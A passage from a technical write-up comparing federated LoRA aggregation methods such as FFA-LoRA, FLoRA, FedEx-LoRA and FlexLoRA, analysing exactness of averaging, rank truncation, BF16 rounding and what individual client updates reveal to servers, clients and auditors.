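With evenly split data and no privacy noise, FFA-LoRA scored 87.1% on MNLI in Sun and colleagues' tests, against 86.9% for LoRA. On the GSM8K maths problems with LLaMA-7B, it scored 17.1% against LoRA's 15.7%. These scores would be much lower if clients had lost 99.6% of what they needed to learn.

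The r/d figure assumes that inputs are spread evenly in all directions, whereas real inputs are strongly correlated. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*, derive the best B for a fixed A₀ in linear regression:

B* = ΔW* · Σ · A₀ᵀ(A₀ΣA₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Here ΔW* is the ideal change and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the client's inputs. When Σ is a multiple of the identity, B*A₀ is the projection of ΔW* onto the row space of A₀. When the components of the input are correlated, B can use a direction that A₀ preserves to approximate the effect of one it removes.

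With the unlucky draw A₀ = (1, 0), client 2 loses the second input coordinate, which its task depends on. If the two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives B₂ = (0, 0.9)ᵀ. Client 2 then estimates the second coordinate from the first and reproduces 81% of the variance of its target output. But its weight change has rows (0, 0) and (0.9, 0), so someone reading the weights would conclude that client 2 had learned about the first coordinate. Good accuracy under FFA-LoRA therefore doesn't imply that the weight change has the right input directions.

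A client also has many layers to train, and different combinations of changes can produce the same behaviour. If A₀ blocks a change in one layer, training may find a substitute in another. The results of Chen, Guo and colleagues fit this explanation. On RoBERTa-large, FFA-LoRA performed about as well as the other methods when many layers had adapters, but worse when few did. On handwritten digits, with a single adapted matrix of 784 inputs at rank 16, its accuracy levelled off at around 55%. That is poor for such an easy task, but far above the 10% expected from guessing, even though r/d is only 2%.

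Ordinary LoRA faces a milder version of the same restriction, because its A also starts out random and may not move much. Malekmohammadi, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA*, show that under plain gradient descent, training B with a frozen A is the same as fully fine-tuning the weights with every gradient G replaced by

G · A₀ᵀA₀

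up to a constant. They show that this also holds approximately for ordinary LoRA when the learning rate is small. Averaged over random draws of A₀, the replacement gradient points in the right direction, but in any one draw the random error is much larger. Their signal-to-noise ratio is r/(m + 1) for a matrix with m inputs, which again comes to 0.4% for r = 16 and m = 4,096. A FedIT client's first upload may therefore lie mostly in the row space of the initial A as well. Unlike an FFA-LoRA client, though, it can leave that space as training continues.

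### Uploads in the same coordinates

A common A₀ also makes the uploads much easier to compare, because column k of every client's B multiplies the same row k of A₀. If A₀'s rows are linearly independent, each product BA₀ comes from exactly one B, which removes the refactoring ambiguity. The same update therefore can't appear with reversed signs or rotated factors, which could completely change the average in FedIT.

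Finding a client change is simpler too. If the client received Bₜ and returned Bᵢ, its change is

(Bᵢ − Bₜ)A₀

so the server can subtract the B's directly, whereas with two trained factors it has to subtract products. The result has rank at most r, where an ordinary LoRA client change can reach 2r.

The cosine similarity between two clients' B matrices nearly equals the similarity between their full updates. The inner product of B₁A₀ and B₂A₀ depends on A₀ only through the r × r matrix A₀A₀ᵀ. For random rows with 4,096 entries, this matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, since the rows have similar lengths and a typical cosine between two of them is 1.6%. In the two-client example, B₁ and B₂ are perpendicular, so the server can tell directly from them that the clients changed different outputs.

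These advantages hold only within one federation. Another federation would normally draw a different A₀, so a classifier trained on one federation's raw B matrices probably wouldn't work on another's. The common coordinates also don't help anyone who sees only the average.

### Where the client-specific information sits

Several papers report that B holds most of what distinguishes clients, which suggests that freezing A preserves much of the information an analyst wants. Guo and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-large for three clients, using RTE, a dataset about whether one text follows from another. The clients' A matrices were more similar to each other than their B matrices were, and the B matrices became less similar as the clients' data diverged. They conclude that A learns general knowledge while B captures what is specific to each client.

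Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, suggest a simpler explanation, that the A's are similar because they all started from the same random values. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on classification and on summarisation, with the same or different random seeds. With the same seed, the A's were very similar even across the two tasks. With different seeds, the A's had little in common even on the same task, whereas the B's remained relatively similar. They also found that between an early checkpoint and the final one, A barely changed direction and B accounted for most of the change.

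The seed experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the A's are similar because they learned the same things, since similarity from shared knowledge should persist when the seed changes. Starting from the same A₀ can keep the A's similar even when training moves them in unrelated directions. If two clients each move A by 20% of A₀'s length in such directions, the resulting matrices still have a cosine similarity of 0.96. B starts at zero, so its similarity reflects only training. Comparing the two similarities therefore makes A look more general than it may be.

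Guo and colleagues also argue from a regression model, in which the best A for a fixed B doesn't depend on the distribution of the client's inputs, while the best B for a fixed A does. That is correct, but the best A still depends on ΔW*, the change the client is trying to learn. In the two-client example, with B fixed at (1, 1)ᵀ/√2, the best A is (1/√2, 0) for client 1 and (0, 1/√2) for client 2. These are perpendicular, so A would be just as client-specific as B. The argument therefore applies only to clients that need the same change but have different inputs.

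Ban and Ji's experiment doesn't show that A learns nothing client-specific, either. A small change in A during training would hardly affect the similarity between clients' whole matrices, but it could still reflect a client's data. A fairer test would subtract the initial A₀ from each client's A and compare only the changes.

The two explanations agree about B, and later measurements support them. In *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave two clients sentiment data and two others question-answering data from QNLI. After brief local training, the B matrices were very similar between clients with the same task and much less similar between clients with different tasks. The A matrices showed no consistent pattern. The products BA also separated the tasks, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues prefer B because comparing it takes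 less computation. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since the inner product of two products BA needs only the r × r matrices B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ.

Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CF-LoRA*, found the same pattern in 12 clients with sentiment data but different label mixes. As the mixes diverged, the distance between the B's grew rapidly while the distance between the A's stayed fairly stable. They also took this as a sign that A holds general information, but their clients started from identical factors, so Ban and Ji's objection applies. Their scheme groups clients by their B's, then freezes a shared A and averages B only within each group. An analyst with one group's model would see a blend of fewer, more similar clients.

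How much clients' changes conflict may also depend on layer depth. In tests with ten clients, *FedTreeLoRA* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that sharing only the shallow layers gave much better accuracy than sharing only the deep ones, and that sharing only the deep ones was worse than sharing none. This suggests that clients' changes conflict most in deep layers, so an analyst looking for differences between clients might start with the B matrices there. Accuracy is only indirect evidence, though, because it shows where averaging does harm and not what the weights contain.

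B is therefore the better place to look for what is specific to a client, which helps anyone analyzing FFA-LoRA uploads. But telling a sentiment client from a question-answering client is much easier than finding out what either learned.

### Alternating between A and B

Chen, Guo and colleagues propose RoLoRA, which trains the two matrices in alternate rounds. Clients train B with A fixed in odd rounds, and A with B fixed in even rounds. The fixed matrix is the same for all clients, so every round's average is exact. Over many rounds, A can turn towards the inputs that matter. In the regression model where FFA-LoRA gets stuck, Chen, Guo and colleagues prove that the angle between A and the correct input direction shrinks exponentially.

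FFA-LoRA and RoLoRA both upload one matrix per round, but RoLoRA loses less accuracy as the number of clients grows. On MNLI at rank 4, going from 3 clients to 50 reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 83.0% for RoLoRA, from 84.6% to 70.0% for FFA-LoRA, and from 86.2% to 52.6% for LoRA with separate averaging. Each client also had less data in the larger federation.

When clients train B, their changes share the same input space, so a server that sees individual uploads can see how the changes differ in their outputs. In rounds that train A, the changes share the output space of the current B and differ in which inputs they respond to. If clients in the two-client example start from A = (1, 1)/√2 and train B, the average is B = (0.35, 0.35)ᵀ. In the next round, the best A is (1.41, 0) for client 1 and (0, 1.41) for client 2, so the server sees the two input directions that FFA-LoRA hid.

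An outsider learns nothing more in this case, because the two A's average to (0.71, 0.71) and the shared update still has ¼ in every entry. The server's view also depends on how often a client takes part. A client that joins for one round reveals either its outputs or its inputs, and even a client that joins for two rounds starts the second from a model that others have changed. The server might therefore need uploads from several rounds to connect a trigger to the behaviour it causes.

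Liu and colleagues' LA-LoRA alternates between training A and training B at every local step instead of every round. This avoids the noise-times-noise term within a step, but both factors change before the upload, so averaging them separately is no longer exact.

### Keeping one factor at home

FedSA-LoRA follows from Guo and colleagues' view that A is general and B is specific. Clients train both matrices but send only A. The server averages the A's, and client i continues with

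BᵢĀ

where Bᵢ is its own. There is no single global update to release, only a shared Ā and a different adapter for each client. The server can't compute any client change, because it never sees a B.

Under plain gradient descent, the difference between the A a client received and the A it returned is built from the layer's input vectors during training, just like the input directions in Petrowitsch and colleagues' trigger search. Someone could therefore try that search on these differences, though it would show at most what the client's data contained.

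Ban and Ji's Fed-ALoRA does the opposite, with clients sharing B and keeping A local. They trained eight clients, each on a different language task, and evaluated every client on all the tasks. The average score for word overlap with the reference answers was 66.3 when clients shared B and 44.3 when they shared A. This supports their claim that B carries the knowledge that transfers between clients. The result doesn't count against FedSA-LoRA for its intended purpose of serving each client's own data. A Fed-ALoRA upload would show the server which outputs a client changed, but not exactly which inputs triggered the change.

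### Drawing a new A every round

SPRA-LoRA, from Malekmohammadi and colleagues, keeps A frozen within a round but draws a new random A for the next. Each round, clients reset B to zero, train it and upload it. The server multiplies each client's B by the matching A, averages the products and adds the result to the model's weights. Over several rounds, the total update can use many more input directions than any single A allows.

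The two-client example shows what this can restore. After a round with A = (1, 1)/√2, the model contains the matrix of ¼s. Suppose the next draw is A = (1, −1)/√2, and each client again fits what is still missing from its target as closely as it can:

client 1's change: rows (½, −½) and (0, 0)

client 2's change: rows (0, 0) and (−½, ½)

Their average has rows (¼, −¼) and (−¼, ¼). Adding it to the first round's result gives diag(½, ½), the exact average of the two targets, which FFA-LoRA could not reach. A server with the individual uploads can recover both targets completely, because client 1's two changes add up to diag(1, 0) and client 2's to diag(0, 1).

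In real training, however, two random draws would be only nearly perpendicular, and covering the whole input space would take at least 256 rounds at r = 16 and d = 4,096. During those rounds, the shared model would keep changing, and so would what each client still has to learn. A client that joined only a few rounds would reveal only a small part of its change to the server.

Each upload is easy to interpret on its own, because B starts at zero and its product with A is the client's change to the weights. B's from different rounds are in different coordinates, and so are B's from the same round if clients draw their A's separately, which the scheme allows. To compare these uploads, the server has to compare the products of B and A instead of the B's alone.

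Redrawing A seems to improve accuracy more on some tasks than on others. In one of Malekmohammadi and colleagues' tests, 20 clients with different ranks trained LLaMA-3.2-3B on commonsense reasoning. FFA-LoRA averaged 65.2%, and SPRA-LoRA, which redraws A, scored about 10 points higher even with the same learning rate for all clients. Adjusting the learning rate to each client's rank raised the average only slightly more, to 76.9%. With 40 clients training RoBERTa-base on a set of language-understanding tasks, redrawing A raised the average only from 78.8% to 80.3%, and rank-dependent learning rates raised it further to 83.3%.

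## FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA: exact sums kept in different places

FFA-LoRA gets an exact average by freezing A. FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA let clients train both matrices, and the combined model still contains exactly Σ pᵢBᵢAᵢ. With N clients, that average can have rank up to Nr, more than a rank-r adapter can hold, so both schemes put some or all of it into the base weights. An analyst who compares the wrong pair of matrices can miss much or all of the change.

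### Stacking the factors

FLoRA's server doesn't average the factors. It places the clients' A matrices one below another and their B matrices side by side:

A(stack) = [p₁A₁ ; p₂A₂ ; …]

B(stack) = [B₁ , B₂ , …]

where a semicolon starts a new block of rows. When these are multiplied, column k of the stacked B meets only row k of the stacked A, and both come from the same client. There are no cross terms:

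B(stack)·A(stack) = p₁B₁A₁ + p₂B₂A₂ + … = the exact average

Wang, Shen and colleagues apply the weight pᵢ to only one of the two factors, which avoids FedIT's weights of pᵢ². The stacked blocks can have different heights, so clients can train at different ranks. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), a project on image models, stacked adapters outside federated learning. In the three layers it checked, the product of the stacked factors differed from the weighted sum by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

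In the two-client example, the stacked A has rows (½, 0) and (0, ½), the stacked B is the identity matrix, and their product is diag(½, ½).

A stack grows with the number of clients. Ten clients at rank 16 produce a rank-160 stack. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that stack has 1.3 million entries, compared with 131,000 for one client's adapter. At 128 clients, the stack would have as many entries as the full matrix.

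### Taking the stack apart

The server sends the stack to every client, since each client needs the sum to update its copy of the model. Anyone who has the stack and knows the ranks can split it into blocks, multiply each client's two blocks and divide by pᵢ to recover BᵢAᵢ exactly. Without pᵢ, the directions and relative strengths are still right, but the overall size is not. So FLoRA clients can read one another's changes, whereas in FedIT only the server can. Bian and colleagues raise this as a privacy concern.

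The product alone would not show what each client contributed, because other pairs of clients could also have produced diag(½, ½). The stack does show this, because it lists (1, 0)ᵀ with (½, 0), and (0, 1)ᵀ with (0, ½). Ignoring the factors and taking the SVD of their product would discard that information. With a single trainer, there is good reason to do so, since different factors can give the same product.

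FLoRA clients also restart B at zero in every round, so a client's product BA after training is its whole change to the weights for that round. This change has rank at most r.

Comparing clients is harder. Wang, Shen and colleagues have clients initialise their adapters locally, which suggests that each client draws its own random A. If so, two clients with the same data could have almost unrelated input directions, as Ban and Ji's adapters from different seeds did. Output directions are therefore probably the safer basis for comparing FLoRA clients.

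Wang, Shen and colleagues recognise that clients could infer each other's adapters, so they propose splitting every adapter into rank-1 pieces, each a column of B with its row of A, and stacking all the pieces in random order. With ten clients at rank 16, anyone reading the stack sees 160 pieces per matrix and doesn't know which 16 came from the same client.

But every piece is still intact, and a client can recognise and remove its own. If clients have different amounts of data, the lengths of the A rows might also reveal which pieces came from the same client, because the rows start out with similar lengths, may not change much in training, and are multiplied by pᵢ. At rank 1, as in the example, each piece is one client's entire change, so shuffling hides only which client made it.

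### After the product joins the base

Each client adds the stack's product to its base weights and begins the next round with a new adapter:

next base = current base + Σ pᵢBᵢAᵢ

This addition does not keep the blocks separate. Subtracting one round's base from the next round's base gives the exact average for that round, with the limits of any exact average. An outsider who has only the final model and the original base can recover only the sum of these averages over all rounds.

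That sum can still have a much higher rank than a FedIT adapter. Three rounds with ten clients at rank 16 can give a difference of rank 480, where FedIT would give at most 16. To keep individual clients' updates readable, the server has to save the stacks, because the model no longer contains them. Just after a restart, the product of a FLoRA adapter's matrices is zero, although the model may have changed a great deal.

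### FedEx-LoRA: an adapter and a remainder

Singhal and colleagues wanted exact averages without restarting the adapters. In FedEx-LoRA, the server averages the factors separately, as in FedIT, and adds what this misses to the base weights:

next adapter = B̄, Ā

next base = current base + (Σ pᵢBᵢAᵢ − B̄Ā)

When a client runs the model, it adds B̄Ā to the new base. The two B̄Ā terms cancel, leaving the old base plus the exact average. The remainder in brackets is the aggregation gap that is lost in FedIT. FedEx-LoRA stores it in the base. Clients never train this remainder, so its high rank doesn't increase the number of trainable parameters.

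In the two-client example, the adapter has ¼ in every entry, and the base weights change by the matrix with rows (¼, −¼) and (−¼, ¼). These two parts are orthogonal and each has energy ¼, so their energies add up to the exact average's ½. Someone who inspects only the adapter misses half the energy and sees only the direction (1, 1)/√2, which is neither client's direction.

The split can be much more uneven in size and still be serious. In the FedIT example with similar A's, the base changes by the matrix with rows (0, 0.05) and (0, −0.05). This matrix has only 1% of the energy but contains all the information that distinguished the clients' inputs.

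The remainder is zero unless clients differ in both A and B, so someone looking for signs that clients learned different things could start with the change it makes to the base weights. Singhal and colleagues did not have this use in mind.

The remainder doesn't identify the clients, though, and its content depends on how they factored their updates. In the example with similar A's, reversing the signs of both of client 2's factors puts the large part in the base and the small part in the adapter. Only the sum of the two parts is unaffected by the choice of factors.

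Clients receive less information about one another in FedEx-LoRA than in FLoRA. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the server send the remainder as two thin matrices, computed by finding a basis for its columns or rows. That basis describes the remainder as a whole, without separating the clients' blocks. With only two clients, though, either one can recover the other's product by subtracting its own from the exact average. To save bandwidth, the server can send a truncated remainder, which makes the average inexact again.

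On eight commonsense reasoning datasets with Llama 3.2 3B, FedEx-LoRA averaged 86.0%, against 83.6% for FedIT, 77.4% for FFA-LoRA and 86.4% for central training. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Mistral-7B scored 16.5% with FedEx-LoRA and 15.0% with FedIT. Differences were smaller for text generation with GPT-2, measured by BLEU, a score for overlap with reference texts. At rank 4, FedEx-LoRA scored 68.2 and FedIT 67.6.

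The reasoning and maths tests used a single aggregation, so no client trained on base weights that had changed. FLoRA would have produced the same model from the same uploads. The scores therefore measure the benefit of averaging exactly. The three clients held random samples of the same data, so the average probably lost little of what any of them had learned.

### Where the next round starts

The next round can start from any adapter, as long as the base weights absorb the difference between that adapter and the exact sum. Singhal and colleagues compared three choices of starting adapter with RoBERTa-base at rank 4 on six language-understanding datasets from the GLUE benchmark. The table shows each choice applied to the two-client example, with each matrix written as its two rows.

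| Starting adapter | Its product in the example | Movement of the base | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged factors (FedEx-LoRA) | (¼, ¼), (¼, ¼) | (¼, −¼), (−¼, ¼) | 84.39 |
| Each client's own factors | Client 1: (1, 0), (0, 0); client 2: (0, 0), (0, 1) | Client 1: (−½, 0), (0, ½); client 2: (½, 0), (0, −½) | 78.41 |
| New adapter with product zero | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (½, 0), (0, ½) | 53.46 |

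The adapter and base add up to diag(½, ½) in every row, so all three choices give the same model after the first aggregation. The scores differ because of how clients trained afterwards. FedIT scored 83.42 on the same datasets, so making the average exact gained about one point, while restarting the adapters lost 31. On CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, the restarted version's answers had zero correlation with the correct ones.

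When clients keep their own factors, each needs a different base. With two clients, client 1's base then contains half of client 2's change minus half of its own, so the clients no longer share one "before" model to subtract.

FLoRA uses the new adapter, yet Wang, Shen and colleagues report that it consistently beat FedIT when they trained TinyLlama and two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with ten clients. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations, LLaMA fine-tuned on the Wizard instructions scored 4.21 with FLoRA and 3.07 with FedIT. But the experiments ran for only one to three rounds, and the MT-bench result comes from a single round, so no adapter restarted.

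The FLoRA paper's comparison may also have put FedIT at a disadvantage. The paper describes FedIT's clients, like FLoRA's, as initialising their adapters locally. If each client drew its own random A, averaging the A's separately from the B's would do far more damage than if all clients had started from the same A. Many of the paper's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, are also close to the 25% expected from guessing.

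Bian and colleagues left FLoRA out of an image-classification comparison in which clients had different ranks, between 2 and 8, because FLoRA failed to converge. In another test on the same images, it reached 75.5% with 2 local epochs per round, against 77.1% for LoRA-FAIR. With 10 local epochs per round and a fifth as many rounds, which kept total training the same, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. Stacking works with any mix of ranks, and Wang, Shen and colleagues trained with ranks from 4 to 64, so the mixed ranks alone probably didn't cause the failure.

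Other reruns fit the same pattern. *FLoRIST* (2025) measured 29.0% for FLoRA on TinyLlama, slightly above FedIT's 28.4% but below FFA-LoRA's 31.6%. In *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025), FLoRA needed 492 rounds to reach a target score on MNLI, while FedEx-LoRA needed 314. Both papers attribute FLoRA's weak results to the restarts. The most direct evidence comes from *FedMomentum* (2026), which tested merging and restarting in ordinary central training, where there are no clients to aggregate. Merging and restarting still slowed learning and led to a worse final result.

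The likely reason is that a new adapter can at first learn only through the few input directions in its random A. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) treats the restart as a separate kind of noise, equal in size to the discarded B. That overstates the loss, since the base still contains the old adapter's full update. The restart discards only the useful input directions learned in earlier rounds.

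The number of local steps therefore matters as much as the exact sum for reading client changes. The stack holds a clean and complete record of a FLoRA client's change if the client trains for long enough, but with only a few steps per round the record is closer to an FFA-LoRA upload, confined mostly to that round's random input directions.

### Diffing against a base that moves

With FedIT and FFA-LoRA, the base weights never change, so the adapter's product is the whole difference from the original model. Under FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA, an analyst has to use the full weights:

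change since the start = (current base + current BA) − original base

For a single client's change within a round, the base cancels, and only the adapters' products remain.

| | FLoRA | FedEx-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Client change in one round | BᵢAᵢ | BᵢAᵢ − (received BA) |
| Average client change in one round | Next base − current base | (Next base + next BA) − (current base + current BA) |
| Change since the start | Current base − original base | (Current base + current BA) − original base |

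A FedEx-LoRA adapter is easy to mistake for an ordinary LoRA file. If a release contains only the adapter and names the original model as its base, it includes the last round's B̄Ā but omits the remainders from every round, so a user who loads it runs a different model from the one the clients trained. The omitted remainders can have many more directions than the adapter. With three clients at rank 4, each remainder has rank at most 8, so 50 rounds could change the base in up to 400 directions, compared with 4 for the adapter.

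Other methods that merge updates into the base from round to round need the same care. *FedSmoothLoRA* (2026) does this, as does FRLoRA, an earlier method it describes. FedSmoothLoRA then builds a separate starting adapter for each client to match the local model that client reached in the previous round, so an analyst would need each client's starting adapter as well as the current base.

### Updates too small to store

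The sums described so far are exact mathematically, but rounding can make them inexact when the weights are stored. Many models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a server adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1 and the change is lost. If it adds 0.005, the result rounds up to about 1.0078, so the weight changes by 0.0078 instead of 0.005.

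Repeated merging makes this worse. Ten merges that each add 0.003 should bring the weight to 1.03, but a server that rounds after every merge would leave it at 1. The server could avoid this by keeping the base in a more precise format and rounding only the copies that clients run.

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured how much of a LoRA adapter's update was lost when they merged it into the BF16 weights of Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model. The median entry of the update was only 1.5% of the step between neighbouring BF16 values, and 2.6% of entries were large enough to change a weight. The merge kept 34% of the update's norm, or about 12% of its energy, and the stored change had a cosine similarity of about 0.26 with the trained one. When they merged the same adapter into a release that stores most of the affected weights in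 8 or 4 bits, the merge kept 7% of the norm, and the 4-bit weights didn't change at all.

These figures are probably near the worst case, since Sandha and colleagues deliberately kept their update small. Larger updates are better preserved. In their tests, the adapter kept 7% of its norm after 5 training steps and 34% after 100. But a federated server merges averages, which are smaller than single clients' changes, and may merge them after short local training.

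FedEx-LoRA's remainder is especially vulnerable to rounding because it is a second-order quantity and often much smaller than the average. If rounding removes the remainder, the base doesn't change and FedEx-LoRA becomes FedIT. Singhal and colleagues loaded their base models in BF16. If their server also added updates in that format, rounding could have contributed to the poor score for restarted adapters, which rely on the base to hold everything learned.

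A stored change with a cosine of 0.26 might still be readable. Its component along the trained update has about 9% of the original strength, and if the rest is spread over thousands of directions, the trained directions could still have the largest singular values. But Sandha and colleagues warn against treating rounding as random noise, because whether an entry changes depends on the size of its base weight. Someone would have to run an SVD to check whether the trained directions still stand out.

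The effect on behaviour varies. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained models to ignore misleading hints and compared 51 LoRA adapters before and after merging them into BF16 weights. Only 3 of the 51 merged models met the criteria set beforehand, which required the same answer as before merging on at least 99% of test prompts and a change of no more than two percentage points in each of three main rates.

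Most of those rates differed only slightly, though, and agreement never fell below 92%. The clearest loss came with a reinforcement-learning method, whose merged Gemma models followed unfamiliar kinds of misleading hints 5.9 points more often than the unmerged ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin think rounding erased part of a small, widely spread update, but they didn't test this separately.

*Sol-H3* (2026) separated the effect of storage format from other sources of error in a video model. Merging an adapter into BF16 weights changed the model's prediction by 35% relative to running the adapter separately, and keeping the merged weights in 32 bits reduced this difference to 6%. The test covered only one input at one generation step, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the finished video.

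A diff of the rounded weights still gives an auditor a correct account of the released model, because a change erased by rounding has no effect on that model. But the diff is then a poor account of what the clients' training did, which the auditor can recover only from saved uploads or stacks.

### Stacking only a shared part

Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SDFLoRA*, apply stacking to part of each client's adapter. Every client trains two LoRA modules together, one shared and one private:

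client's update = B(shared)·A(shared) + B(private)·A(private)

It uploads the shared module and keeps the private one for its own later rounds. The server stacks the shared modules, reduces the result to a fixed rank by truncated SVD and sends it back as the next shared module. There is no restart, and the base weights stay fixed. (Their formulas for the stack multiply both factors by pᵢ, but the weighted sum that they derive from it requires pᵢ on only one.)

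The server can read each client's shared module from the uploads, but other clients receive only the reduced version, in which the SVD has mixed the blocks. Only the client itself can compute its full change.

It is also unclear what the shared module leaves out. Shen and colleagues intend it to capture transferable knowledge and the private module to capture client-specific knowledge, but both are trained on the same loss, which has no term that separates the two. A client-specific behaviour could end up in either module or both, so a client may have learned it even if the server finds no trace of it in the shared module.

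## FlexLoRA: averaging the products and cutting the rank

FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA keep the exact average by moving the part that doesn't fit in a rank-r adapter into the base weights. FlexLoRA drops that part and leaves the base weights unchanged. This produces an ordinary adapter that clients can keep training, but a client's change can disappear completely if it is weak in the average.

### From products to new factors

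Bai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models under Heterogeneous Tasks and Client Resources*, designed FlexLoRA for clients that can't all afford the same rank, but it works in the same way when they can. The server multiplies out each client's BᵢAᵢ, averages the products with weights based on dataset size, and computes the SVD of the result:

Σ pᵢBᵢAᵢ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

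With N clients this sum can have up to Nr terms. The server keeps the r strongest, which is rank truncation, and turns them into new factors:

column k of B = σₖuₖ, row k of A = vₖᵀ

Clients start the next round from this pair. The aggregation gap is exactly the sum of the discarded terms.

Bai and colleagues build the full-size matrix before decomposing it, which is slow. *FLoRIST* gets the same singular values and vectors from the stacked factors, by decomposing each stack and then a small matrix that links the two. For TinyLlama, this took 467 million operations on the server, compared with 3,516 million for FlexLoRA.

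How much FlexLoRA improves on FedIT seems to depend on how long clients train before the server combines their work. When Bai and colleagues gave every client rank 8, the two schemes had almost the same test loss. In *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*, Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues (2026) instead let four clients train for up to five epochs each and merged their adapters once. Averaging A and B separately, as FedIT does, gave a mean AUC of 0.684, no better than the untrained model's 0.687, while FlexLoRA's method gave 0.781. The algebra predicts this difference, because long local training makes FedIT's second-order error large.

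### The smallest total error

FlexLoRA's choice of directions rests on the Eckart–Young theorem. Among all matrices of rank at most r, the truncated SVD is the closest to the original in Frobenius norm, and the squared distance between them is the energy of the discarded directions:

‖M − Mᵣ‖² = σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + …

No other rank-r update, FedIT's included, can therefore have a smaller aggregation gap for the same uploads. (Jeon and colleagues did measure a smaller gap for FedPA-LoRA, but its clients train differently and so upload different adapters.)

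The theorem guarantees that truncation minimises the total squared error across all entries of the average, but it doesn't limit how much of any one client's change is lost. If the clients in the two-client example have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the exact average is diag(0.6, 0.4), with energy 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Truncating it to rank 1 gives diag(0.6, 0), which keeps 69% of the energy and all of client 1's part of the average, but none of client 2's.

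FedIT's update is further from the exact average than FlexLoRA's overall, but closer for client 2. Its rows are (0.36, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.16), and its gap has norm 0.48, compared with 0.40 for FlexLoRA. For an input along client 2's direction, the exact average produces (0, 0.4), FedIT produces (0.24, 0.16), and FlexLoRA produces zero.

When the clients are weighted equally, the two singular values are the same, so the error is the same whether the server keeps client 1's update, client 2's update or FedIT's mixture of the two. Which one it returns depends on the software or on rounding.

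### When a client disappears

The example generalises easily if the clients' changes have no directions in common, meaning that every client's input directions are perpendicular to every other client's, and likewise for the output directions. Take the first round, and write client i's change as its own SVD, with singular values σᵢ₁, σᵢ₂ and so on. The exact average is then

Σ pᵢσᵢₖ · uᵢₖvᵢₖᵀ (summed over all clients i and all their directions k)

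All the u's are perpendicular to each other and so are all the v's, so this sum is already the SVD of the average, and its singular values are the numbers pᵢσᵢₖ. The server sorts them in a single list and keeps the top r. Let c be the last value it keeps. Barring ties, client i disappears entirely when

pᵢσᵢ₁ < c

that is, when even its strongest direction, multiplied by its weight, falls below the cut-off.

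A client risks losing its directions when the rank is cut if it has little data, which makes pᵢ small, or if it trained briefly or at a low learning rate, which makes its singular values small. A client with 1% of the data needs directions ten times as strong as those of a client with 10% to count equally in the average. If ten clients share no directions, a rank-8 adapter also has to leave out at least two of them, however much data they have.

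Changes that all clients share are much more likely to survive the rank cut, because averaging leaves them at full strength. If only three of ten equal clients learned a direction with strength s, its strength in the average is 0.3s, and if only one did, it is 0.1s. A change that few clients learned therefore has to be far stronger than a shared one to survive. This makes auditing harder, because an auditor will often be looking for something that only one client taught the model.

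In later rounds, a client's new change also competes with BₜAₜ, the product left by earlier rounds. The exact average includes this old product at full strength but scales each client's new change by pᵢ. Under exact averaging, a client that takes part repeatedly could still build up its contribution gradually. Truncation can prevent this because it resets any contribution below the cut-off to zero before the next round. In the example with weights 0.6 and 0.4, client 2 receives diag(0.6, 0) and has to relearn its change. If both clients end the second round with the same products as in the first, the server deletes client 2's change again.

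Clients' changes partly overlap in practice, so part of a weak client's change will usually remain in the stronger directions. Complete deletion is the extreme case, and nobody appears to have measured how often real federations come close to it.

### Columns that belong to no client

When clients' directions partly overlap, the columns of the new B are mixtures of them. For the earlier pair of clients with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), truncation to rank 1 leaves only the direction halfway between them, with singular value 0.8. This keeps 94% of the energy but deletes the other singular direction, which was the only sign in the average that the clients had learned more than one direction. An analyst would see what looks like a single client's update, in a direction that neither client learned.

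If the clients share no directions and all the singular values differ, each column comes from one client, as in the example with weights 0.6 and 0.4. But an analyst with only the aggregate can't tell whether this condition holds, and so has no basis for assigning any column of B to a client.

A server that has the individual uploads can at least work out who contributed to each direction. Because uₖ and vₖ are singular vectors of the average,

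σₖ = Σ pᵢ · uₖᵀ(BᵢAᵢ)vₖ

and each term is one client's share of that singular value. In the example just given, the strongest direction gets 0.4 from each client. The columns are still mixtures, but the server knows the proportions. *Breaking the Structural Identity* (2026) uses a similar measure of how well each client's update aligns with each direction, though for a different purpose. Its server sends each client the global directions most relevant to that client's own update. It chooses only among the directions that survived truncation, however, so a client whose directions fell below the cut-off can't get them back this way.

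The new factors are also easier to interpret than ordinary LoRA factors. Immediately after aggregation, the rows of A are perpendicular unit vectors, and the lengths of B's columns are the singular values. Apart from signs and ties between singular values, the product determines the factors until clients start training again. However, the server replaces the clients' factors every round, even if the product has hardly changed, which probably explains why Jeon and colleagues saw the largest jumps between rounds with FlexLoRA.

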